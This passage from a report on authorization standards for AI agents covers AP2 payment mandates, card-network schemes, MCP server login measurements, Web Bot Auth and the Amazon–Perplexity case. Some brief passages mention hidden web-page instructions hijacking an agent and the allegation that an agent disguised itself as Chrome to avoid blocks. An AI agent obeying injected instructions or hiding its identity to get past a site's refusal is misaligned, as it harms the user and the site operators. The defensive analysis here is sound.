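| Flight | `checkout.line_items` | Identifiers of acceptable tickets | The airline |

The last row is awkward because AP2's standard condition lists products by identifier. That works for shoes, but AP2 has no built-in way to express "any flight to Lisbon on Friday". If the agent left the condition out, the mandates would cover anything the two airlines sell for up to $600. The airlines could define a new condition for routes and dates, but any company that doesn't recognize it must treat the condition as failed.

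### What happens to a $640 fare

Suppose the cheapest seat costs $640. The agent's own signing code should stop the purchase, since AP2's documentation suggests checking each closed mandate before signing it. If a bug or a hidden instruction causes that check to fail, the credential provider compares the price of 64,000 cents with the limit of 60,000 and refuses to release a payment token. It must also send back a signed receipt with an error code.

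Two AP2 codes could apply. `invalid_mandate` means the mandate doesn't approve the purchase, and it ends the attempt. `unresolved_constraint` means the provider could not confirm that the conditions were met, and it can bring the traveler back to approve the $640 fare herself. The first fits better because the provider knows the fare is too high, but the second may be more useful to a traveler who is willing to pay another $40.

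A $500 ticket from a third airline would also fail, as would a $580 ticket at 7 p.m. on Thursday. The airline needn't see the ceiling when it sets the fare. If it did, it might raise a $580 fare to $600. An airline that processes its own payments could learn the ceiling, but only after signing the price.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines an agent's spending limit in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 600 to mean $600 would limit the agent to $6.

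### Two tickets, and the running total

Two $580 tickets would each satisfy the ceiling. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate a second time unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. That rule depends on the agent's software following it, although AP2 otherwise treats that software as untrusted. Credential providers and networks may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

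An AP2 mandate can set a frequency and a total budget for repeated purchases, which McGuinness's basic mission design leaves out. Someone has to keep the running total, which is difficult when several companies handle the payments. AP2 doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents, so the traveler's agent has no standard way to pass a narrower mandate to the travel company's agent.

EMVCo, which maintains the specifications for chip cards, is working on a way to track the running total. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own EMVCo, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. EMVCo's *Agentic Payments and Digital Payment Credentials* describes how the company confirmed in November 2025 that it was working on agent payments and later set up a task force. On September 1, 2026, it published a draft framework for "Intent Services", through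 which payment companies could register, look up and update what a consumer authorized. If the traveler gave her agent $2,000 for a year of trips, each company involved could find out how much was left. The service would also record what people plan to buy, so access would need strict limits.

The draft imposes no new requirements on merchants. EMVCo may later add ways to identify the agent in a payment, which it calls "Know Your Agent", and to mark a transaction as agent-initiated.

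### Visa and Mastercard

The two largest networks announced agent schemes within a day of each other in April 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the card number. Visa Intelligent Commerce also replaces the card number with a token. The agent's platform sends Visa the customer's instructions so that Visa can compare them with the payment. Each network writes the terms for its scheme, and banks and agent companies take part by agreement with the network.

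The networks then added specifications for other companies to use. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has an agent sign its web requests so that a merchant can tell it from other automated visitors. That helps the airline decide whether to deal with the agent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, announced on March 5, 2026, is closer to AP2. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* says Verifiable Intent addresses whether the consumer authorized a purchase, whether the agent followed her instructions, and whether anyone can prove it. Mastercard developed it with Google to work with AP2.

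A merchant might therefore have to support several schemes to sell to every customer's agent. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies were trying to reduce that burden in September.

### The FIDO Alliance

The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint or a device PIN instead of a password. On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that two of its working groups would write standards for agents. Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent.

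The Payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing the specifications for purchases. Visa contributed neither of the founding texts, so the group gives it a way to shape a design that began with Google and Mastercard, Visa's main rival. A new Agentic Authentication group covers how a user can let an agent sign in for her without sharing her credentials. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta.

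Only FIDO Alliance members can take part directly in its standards work, and *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* tells everyone else to consider joining. An airline or a consumer group could influence the text only by joining or by persuading a member. The alliance also certifies products, so it could eventually test whether a wallet refuses a $640 fare.

### How liability could bind merchants

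Card networks have used liability for fraud to enforce a technical standard before. From October 2015, the main US networks held whichever side, bank or merchant, had not adopted chip technology liable for most counterfeit-card fraud in shops. Merchants could keep their old terminals, but they were then liable for fraud that a chip reader would have prevented. Online, merchants that use 3-D Secure, in which the bank checks the cardholder's identity, can generally pass fraud losses to the bank.

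A network could treat mandates the same way and make a merchant bear the loss whenever it accepts an agent's order without a valid mandate. No legislature would have to act, since merchants agree to follow network rules as a condition of taking cards. An airline that refused to check mandates would have to give up card payments or accept the extra losses. The penalty would also fall on the company that could have made the check, which most guidance on agents cannot achieve.

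AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others, but its mandates provide evidence that a card network can compare with the customer's complaint. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, applies AP2 only when both the merchant and the agent's platform have declared support, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. A merchant can decline to support AP2 without breaking a rule in either protocol. Mandates will become hard to avoid only if the card networks penalize merchants for ignoring them.

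### The OpenID Foundation and the Decentralized Identity Foundation

The OpenID Foundation's specifications cover access in general, not just payments. South's paper for the foundation is a non-binding analysis. Two of the foundation's specifications are more directly usable, though neither was written specifically for agents.

The Authorization API, from a working group called AuthZEN, standardizes the request that one system sends another to check whether to grant access. The airline's booking system would send a separate policy system four details: the requester (the agent, for the traveler), the action (book), the resource (the seat) and the context (the $580 price). The policy system would return yes or no. The airline could then change its rules for agents without rewriting its booking software, but the API doesn't determine the rules.

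AIMS points to the Shared Signals Framework as the system for warnings between companies. Two companion specifications define the warnings, one for changes during a session and the other for compromised accounts.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) promotes digital credentials that don't depend on one central issuer. It has a Trusted AI Agents working group and hosts an agent identity specification called KYA-OS. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), a guest post for DIF, compared agent protocols by downloads and development activity on November 19. Edwards found that heavily announced specifications were often not widely used, and that identity and delegation had many competing approaches and no clear winner.

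The most downloaded identity project was Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, which identifies the agent making a request but not the person it acts for or what that person allowed. This finding is more credible because Edwards runs cheqd, a decentralized identity company, and might have preferred a different result.

| Text | Who takes part and who decides | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Begun by Google; FIDO members now develop the specification | Draft, version 0.2 |
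| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google; also contributed to FIDO | Published framework, not yet a FIDO standard |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Company specification |
| FIDO's agent specifications | FIDO members | In development |
| EMVCo's framework | EMVCo's Associates, then the public, could comment; six card networks own EMVCo | Draft; comments closed September 30 |
| Authorization API 1.0 | Open to anyone who signs an intellectual property agreement; OpenID members vote on approval | Final |
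| Shared Signals Framework 1.0 | Same as above | Final since September 2025 |
| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | South and an OpenID community group | Paper |
| KYA-OS | DIF | Hosted specification |

AP2 also relies on an unfinished document. Its rules for passing authority from user to agent refer developers to an individual's draft on GitHub.

### What a signature proves

Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that a lack of trust is the main obstacle to purchases by AI agents. He proposes signed consent, meaning human approval that anyone can trace cryptographically to the person who gave it. An agent would need a verifiable identity and clear limits, and the person would have to be able to withdraw its authority at any time. Merchants could then distinguish real orders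 from fraudulent ones.

But a signature shows only that someone approved certain terms, and in AP2 the agent drafts those terms. Suppose the traveler assumes her ticket will be refundable, but the mandate doesn't mention refunds. The agent buys a nonrefundable seat for $580, and every check succeeds. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of her request, which should catch a wrong city but probably not a condition that never came up. If she disputes the charge, the airline can use her approval as evidence.

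The signature may not be hers, because AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to show her the terms and sign with its own key. The airline then relies on that company's claim that she agreed. McConvey (2026) reports in *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* that iProov, a biometrics company, has proposed an experimental protocol that ties evidence of a person's presence and approval to a specific action. This could make impersonation harder, but a person can still approve something she hasn't read.

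Signed limits are still useful, because some of them work even when the user understands little else about the purchase. The traveler may overlook the fare conditions, but she knows what $600 means, and under a single-use mandate she can't lose more than that if every company follows the rules. AP2's designers similarly accept that an attacker may trick an agent into a poor choice, and they rely on the limits to contain the damage. Signed consent therefore makes delegation safer by capping the loss. It does much less to ensure that she gets the ticket she wanted, and it may weaken her position when she asks for a refund.

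PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize the payment.

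## What deployed agents follow in practice

Many deployed agents and servers make little or no use of the permission standards. In the largest test of live MCP servers, about 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, and only 30% used OAuth. Shopping agents from Perplexity and Meta work through the customer's own login instead of a token issued to the agent. Amazon has told both companies to keep their agents out of its store, blocked Meta's and sued Perplexity.

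### Counting servers that ask for a login

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of MCP in FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 possible addresses, sent each the message that opens an MCP connection, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

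A smaller study in July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested servers more thoroughly. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code repositories, MCP directories and website certificate records, and confirmed 640 servers. Padilla examined 414 of them with Corvus, a purpose-built tool that tries out a server's functions and looks for weaknesses.

| Study | Who ran it | Sample | Main result |
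|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Fudan University and Central South University | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, 29.00% used static tokens or API keys |
| Padilla | Independent researcher at CobaltoSec | 414 live remote servers | 91.8% did not use OAuth |

The two results are closer than they look. Servers that check an API key also lack OAuth, so the larger study's comparable figure is about 70%, against Padilla's 91.8%. Sampling probably explains much of the remaining difference. Padilla's sources included sites such as Hugging Face, where many people publish experiments, and a tool that tries out a server's functions works best on servers that anyone can access.

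Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in the third round, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers publish servers quickly and without a security review. But some may have been demonstrations that had served their purpose, and nine had critical flaws that their owners either fixed or removed by shutting the server down.

Both studies give equal weight to every server, whether it is a student's abandoned demo or handles a million requests a day, so the share of agent traffic protected by OAuth could be much higher than 30%. Neither sample includes servers that run on a user's own computer or can be reached only from inside a company's network.

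### Open servers can still follow MCP

Authorization is optional in MCP, so the 40.55% figure does not measure noncompliance. A server that reports the weather or searches public documents may not need to identify its callers. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data.

One was a company's customer database. Its owner had meant it for internal use but forgot to add a login, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. That fails even a loose reading of MCP's requirement of "proper access controls". Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without any access control. A stranger who can run commands can often read the machine's files, including any keys stored there.

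OAuth is the most common method among servers that check callers, with 2,428 servers using it and 2,312 using static tokens or API keys. These static credentials normally work until someone replaces them. They suit a developer who sets up a server for herself, but they give a customer no standard way to log in, see what an agent is asking for and agree to it. AIMS would rule out static credentials for agents.

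### Flaws behind the login

A server can use OAuth and still let an attacker in. To measure how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised self-registration, because they could not automate tests on servers where a developer must register by hand. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, which left 119.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, for a total of 325. Flaws in self-registration affected 96.6% of the servers, and 85.7% had flaws related to what the researchers call open client environments, where the MCP client runs on a user's machine or somewhere else where secrets can't be reliably protected. Such clients depend on protections like PKCE and a strict check of the return address. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account. The researchers reported them to the affected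 companies and obtained nine entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

About two-thirds of the 119 servers also connected to another service on the user's behalf. Such a server has to track which approval belongs to which user across both connections, or it can become a confused deputy.

The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the researchers selected only servers that supported self-registration. The 96.6% figure therefore can't be generalized to servers that register clients another way, but it does support the MCP maintainers' decision to deprecate self-registration.

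### Nobody's standard sets the defaults

Coding agents commonly let the user choose between confirming each command and letting the agent run unattended. None of the main permission standards specifies which should be the default. MCP's advice to confirm sensitive operations is not binding, and AIMS sets no threshold for approval. The company that makes the agent therefore chooses the default, which the user or her employer may be able to change, depending on the product.

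### Employers as gatekeepers

At work, an administrator, rather than the user, may decide what an agent can access. MCP's extension for businesses lets an administrator give an agent access to the calendar system but not to payroll.

Zhou and colleagues found this kind of control by accident. Of the 1,118 servers with self-registration, 699 remained after they removed duplicates and servers that needed no login. They could not test 316 of these (about 45%) because of strict enterprise access controls, which means that many operators advertised self-registration but still kept strangers out.

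### Web Bot Auth: signed requests

Visitors to public websites have no employer to vouch for them, and sites have long relied on weak signals to recognize automated visitors. A browser or bot usually sends a user-agent string, a short label such as the browser's name, but it can send any label. A site can also publish a `robots.txt` file asking bots to stay away from certain pages. The IETF's AI Preferences group is extending such requests to cover AI training and other uses. Flanagan notes that the group's work does not enforce publishers' preferences or authenticate visitors.

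A second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on authentication. If the company behind the traveler's agent adopted the method, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at an address on its own domain.
2. When the agent contacts the airline, it signs parts of the request with the private key and indicates where to find the public one. The signed parts include the airline's domain and an expiry time, so a copy won't work at another site or for long.
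3. The airline fetches the public key and checks the signature. A content network such as Cloudflare, which passes traffic between visitors and websites, can do this for all its customers.
4. The airline or the network then applies its own rules. It may admit the agent, limit how many pages it can load, or refuse it.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the company's private key. The airline no longer has to trust a label that anyone can copy, and if the agent misbehaves, the airline knows which company to complain to.

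The airline still doesn't know whether the traveler exists or what she asked for. The signature would also be valid if a hidden instruction on a web page had taken over the agent, because the same software would still sign the requests. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares the web's new identity layer for agents to learning who is knocking without learning whether to open the door.

Signing is also voluntary, and agent companies have mixed incentives. An agent that identifies itself may get past filters meant for spam bots, but it also becomes easy to block on sites that want no outside agents. A site can learn very little from an unsigned request, which may come from a person, an old browser or an agent whose operator doesn't want it noticed. Web Bot Auth will therefore work best on sites that treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

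### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, ran into this problem with Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the assistant works. The user asks for a product, and the assistant sends screenshots of her browser to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and her own browser makes the request to Amazon. The assistant needs no OAuth token because the browser is already logged in to her Amazon account.

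Before Perplexity released Comet, its AI browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon alleged that Comet instead identified itself as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

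Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon does stand to lose advertising revenue if agents skip sponsored listings and go straight to the cheapest suitable product. This gives it a commercial reason to block them in addition to its security concerns, which may still be valid.

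On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access because Perplexity had continued after Amazon demanded that it stop. She relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept accessing Facebook on behalf of Facebook users. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

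### Who "accesses" a website?

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. Every request to Amazon came from the customer's browser and none came from Perplexity's servers, so the customer was the one who accessed the store.

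The judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary customers could face criminal charges for using an AI browser against a site's wishes. A ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", the court wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

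The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. Ropes & Gray advise developers that the result depended on how Comet was built and that a system whose own servers contact the website might be treated differently. If the traveler's agent worked inside her browser, its developer would have a good defense under this ruling. The defense would be much weaker if the agent ran in the developer's data center and contacted the airline from there without the airline's permission.

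That is an odd basis for deciding what agents may do, because the traveler gave the same instruction in both cases. It could also lead companies to have agents use the customer's logged-in browser for legal reasons, when a token limited to searching for fares would be safer.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

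### Amazon turns to its terms of use

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its decision did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Soon afterward, on September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

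LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ Labs is a precedent for losing on hacking law and winning on contract. hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorized access. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in December 2022 with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. An important difference from Amazon's case is that hiQ itself violated the agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, while Comet acts for customers who have real accounts.

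Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined its request to remove the Amazon store from Muse. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents buy for people. Amazon also planned to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

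Some of Amazon's complaints involve issues that permission standards cover. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps whatever a user shares in secure storage and can use it without seeing it. This arrangement resembles the AIMS rule on keeping credentials away from the model. AIMS would also require Muse to identify itself, and the arrangement doesn't address that part of the complaint.

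Other complaints would remain even if Meta adopted every available standard. Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, which a signature or token would not change. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that outside applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. On that view, an agent needs the service provider's permission as well as the customer's, so the airline could turn away the traveler's agent even if she had signed a valid mandate for a $600 ticket.

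How far the law should support such refusals is a hard question. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees a danger in letting websites set contractual barriers at will, because people could incur serious liability for visiting a site in a way its terms forbid. He also sees a case for enforcing Amazon's clearly stated preference, since operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but he expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

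## Who controls each process, and the risk of capture

Companies that sell agents, logins, network equipment or payment services employ most of the people who write permission standards for agents. This gives these companies many chances to capture the process, although the public record contains no clear case of one doing so. The table compares the rules of the main standards bodies.

| Body | Who may take part | Cost | Who decides | Appeal | Patent terms | What can make the text bind |
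|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, under the Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone may contribute; maintainers join by invitation | Free; foundation dues buy no vote on the text | Core Maintainers, subject to the Lead Maintainers' veto | To the Core Maintainers, then the Leads | Contributors license the patents that their contributions need | Software that departs from it may fail to connect |
| OWASP's agent project | Anyone | Free | Project leaders | Comments on drafts | The license covers copyright, not patents | Contracts, audits and products that refer to it |
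| NIST | Anyone may comment | Free | NIST | Comments on drafts | NIST asks holders of essential patents to offer licenses | Federal rules and purchasing |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Mailing lists are free; meetings charge a fee | Chairs judge consensus; the IESG approves | To the chairs, the area director, the IESG, then the Internet Architecture Board | Participants disclose patents they know of but need not license them | Adoption by large services; contracts |
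| FIDO Alliance | Members | Annual dues | Members and their board | No route for non-members | Members promise not to enforce patents against each other's implementations | Certification; card network rules |
| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs its intellectual property agreement | Free to contribute; voters pay for membership | Working groups, then a vote of members | Objections during public review | Contributors promise not to enforce necessary patents | Certification; contracts |
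| EMVCo | Its six owners; Associates advise | Associates pay fees | The six card networks | Outsiders can only comment | Royalty-free, but outsiders may hold patents | Card network rules |

A company with a patent on something a standard requires can charge everyone who follows the standard. At the IETF, an engineer who proposes a token format must disclose any patent she knows her employer holds on it. The employer may still charge for a license, so the working group has to decide whether to accept that or choose another design.

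### Who can remove the people in charge

According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), the IETF and MCP differ most in how they choose and remove leaders. At the IETF, a committee of ten randomly drawn contributors fills the senior posts, mostly for two-year terms. A person can qualify for the draw by attending three of the last five meetings. If twenty qualified people petition to remove a leader, a second randomly drawn committee can remove the leader by a three-quarters vote.

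MCP's maintainers serve without a time limit. Under the Model Context Protocol's contributor rules, its Core Maintainers can nominate a colleague by majority vote, but the Lead Maintainers must approve the choice. Nobody in the project can remove a Lead Maintainer. Other open-source projects give their leaders less protection. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the core maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, can remove their lead by a large enough majority, and that contributors to Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, elect a seven-member steering committee.

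Bucknall and colleagues found an unusual clause in the Agentic AI Foundation's charter. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, additional Platinum seats and the admission of new projects. Any of the three could therefore keep a competitor's protocol out of the foundation. An MCP Lead Maintainer chairs the foundation's technical committee, and a Core Maintainer is co-chair. Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of abusing these powers.

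### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Later scholars wanted more proof of capture than the fact that an industry likes a rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked for evidence that the rule departs from the public interest and that the industry's actions caused the departure.

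A standards process is captured when it serves some participants at the expense of the people it is supposed to serve. To demonstrate capture, a critic needs to show that an outcome favors a group and would have been different without that group's influence.

Expert influence on a standard can look like capture to outsiders. An engineer at a login company that helps customers manage short-lived credentials may persuade a working group to require them. If specialists with nothing to sell would have given the same advice, the company has benefited without distorting the standard. High attendance is even weaker evidence of capture, since a company can send thirty people to a meeting and still fail to persuade the group.

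A critic can estimate how a standard would have turned out without one of its participants by comparing the text with advice from a disinterested body, looking for a rival proposal that the group passed over, and checking whether the objectors had a workable alternative.

### Thirteen authors, all from companies

Five of the agent drafts submitted to the IETF have thirteen authors between them. The drafts are AIMS, Carleton's grant for hosted agents, Jia and Peng's plan for combining permission requests, Ni and Liu's *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2025), and Rosenberg and Jennings's agentproto use cases (2026).

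| Draft | Authors' employers |
|---|---|
| AIMS | Defakto, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta |
| Carleton's grant | Anthropic |
| Jia and Peng | Huawei (both) |
| Ni and Liu | Huawei (both) |
| Rosenberg and Jennings | Five9, Cisco |

Huawei employs four of the thirteen authors in this sample of drafts, and no other company employs more than one. None works for a consumer group, a university, or the kinds of business that would have to accept agents' tokens, such as an airline, a bank or a shop. The sample is small and leaves out other drafts, including Alibaba's framework, but MCP's eight Core Maintainers all work for technology companies too.

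AIMS brought together competing companies. Its March version had four authors, from Defakto, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) invited comments from three IETF mailing lists by email, and by July employees of OpenAI and Okta had joined as authors. Okta and Ping Identity sell rival login systems, so neither would have had much reason to accept a design that only the other could supply.

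### The same people in several places

Pieter Kasselman, the first author of AIMS, also co-chairs WIMSE, the group that adopted it. He has done so since March 2024, according to the group's history in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*. A month earlier, Kasselman (2024) wrote about the proposed group from a Microsoft address in *Roman Danyliw's Block on charter-ietf-wimse-00-01*. He now works for Defakto, which sells identities for software, and has kept the post. He co-wrote three of the four newer drafts that IDPro's account lists as building on AIMS.

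One of those three drafts addresses a gap in AIMS, which has no good way to ask for approval during a task. Under that draft, an airline could answer a purchase request with a signed challenge. The agent would pass the challenge to a client, which would take it to an authorization server. The server would get the traveler's approval and issue a token for that one transaction.

AIMS depends on WIMSE's specifications for identifiers and credentials, and some AIMS authors also work on those specifications. At the Vienna meeting in July, Yaroslav Rosomakho presented the identifier draft and Brian Campbell presented two others, according to the IETF's notes. Aaron Parecki helped write AIMS, two of MCP's registration documents and Alibaba's framework. Paul Carleton is an MCP Core Maintainer, and his IETF draft builds on AIMS.

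This overlap exists partly because few people understand these protocols well. It also helps keep the protocols consistent with each other, which matters when an agent has to use several of them in one task. But an outsider who disagrees with a shared assumption, such as that every agent is a workload, may have to persuade the same few people in each group.

### What the companies gain

Identity companies such as Defakto, Okta and Ping Identity sell products for managing identities or access, so they benefit when customers stop pasting static keys into settings files and start managing short-lived credentials. The advice to make this switch still passes the test for expertise, because NIST, which sells no such product, recommended short-lived tokens in August. Free software can also issue these credentials.

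Companies that run agents want other services to accept those agents, and prefer standards that match what they have already built. According to IDPro, OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let customers' software log in to their platforms with short-lived credentials of the kind AIMS recommends. AWS can sell hosting that includes such credentials, and Zscaler can check them in the traffic it inspects for companies.

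Telecom companies have more to gain from standards for how agents communicate than from permission standards. In Shenzhen, Yao, Sarker and colleagues, including people from China Mobile, Nokia and Huawei, asked for agent protocols that take account of mobile networks (*Agent Communications Gap Analysis and Way Forward*, 2026). Liang and Yu, from ZTE and China Telecom, expected a decision in early 2027 on whether the 6G standards should refer to the IETF's agent protocols (*6G progress on Multi-Agent collaboration*). If the standards do, network operators may need equipment that supports those protocols, and Huawei, Nokia and ZTE sell network equipment.

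In Vienna, Jonathan Rosenberg, who helped start the IETF's agent work, gave his affiliation as Five9. Five9 sells call-center software, so it would benefit from better voice conversations with agents. These interests are legitimate and common, but they help explain why agentproto's proponents worked on sessions and media first and left permissions to OAuth.

### Three cases that look like capture

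WIMSE's adoption of AIMS deserves suspicion because a Huawei draft on the same subject came first. Ni and Liu published that draft by October 2025 and updated it in February 2026, days before AIMS appeared. In Vienna, a participant called Peter, presumably Huawei's Peter Liu, said he had pushed a similar draft several meetings earlier. Another participant objected to AIMS, citing bias according to one set of IETF notes and muddled definitions according to the other. Nick Steele of OpenAI, one of the recorded supporters, helped write AIMS.

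A draft by Kasselman, one of the group's chairs, overtook an earlier draft by a competitor. But the other chair, Justin Richer, announced the call for adoption, and Peter expressed interest in AIMS instead of opposing it. Both drafts would give agents WIMSE identities, so Defakto would probably have benefited from either. Kasselman had a conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it changed what users will get.

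Agentproto is a better example of how little attendance can achieve. The IETF's list for the Vienna session has 368 names, including 31 from Huawei, 18 from Cisco and 16 from China Mobile. These three companies employed six of the eight people who presented the proposal. Only 38 people supported the proposed scope, so at least 27 of the companies' 65 employees did not. The employees may have helped the proposal get a hearing, but they did not get its scope approved.

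The third case, a security flaw in MCP, comes closer to meeting the test. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official software libraries pass commands from an application's settings to the operating system without checking them. An attacker who can change those settings may be able to run any program on the user's machine. One proposed fix would have restricted applications to starting verified servers. Bucknall and colleagues report that Anthropic denied this was a vulnerability in MCP, saying that the protocol assumes the settings are trustworthy and that application developers must protect them.

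That answer saved the library maintainers work and left it to developers elsewhere. It came from Anthropic four months after the company gave MCP away. But the fix would have stopped existing local servers from starting until their developers supplied the necessary files, so an independent committee might have rejected it too. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the maintainers had a less disruptive remedy and refused it for Anthropic's benefit.

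### Who is missing

A few people at the agentproto session came from groups that represent the public. The attendance list includes one person from Consumers International, two from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (one of them an intern), and four from the IO Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit. The only African organization listed is the Internet Society's Nigerian chapter. Dozens of people gave no affiliation, so these are minimum figures, and the list doesn't show who spoke. Even so, Huawei alone had more than four times as many attendees as those three groups combined.

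Drafting is probably more unequal than attendance. IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* includes an older one-year count of authors by employer. China Mobile accounted for 2.57% of them and the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, for 0.04%, or one person. Mailing lists are free to join, but few charities or small companies can pay someone to follow several of them for years.

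A large airline can assign engineers to check signed grants, receive warnings about stolen tokens and update its login server. A small service, such as a guesthouse that takes bookings through its own website, may have to buy all this from a vendor or turn agents away. A traveler who runs her own agent has a similar problem because no large platform vouches for it.

These arrangements favor large platforms, but that alone doesn't establish capture. An airline has to trust someone, and vouching for strangers is hard under any design. Consumer groups might still have changed the priorities, for example by asking the authors to test approval screens on ordinary people.

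### Do Not Track and Encrypted Media Extensions

Two earlier disputes at the W3C show how companies can get their way through a standard or in spite of one. In 2011, the W3C formed a group to standardize Do Not Track, a signal that browsers send to ask websites not to track the user. The privacy advocates, browser makers and advertising companies in the group could not agree on what a website had to stop doing when it received the signal.

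Microsoft then turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers argued that a default setting did not express the user's choice, and the main American advertising alliance left the group in 2013. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had implemented the design. By then browsers had been sending the signal for years, but most websites had ignored it.

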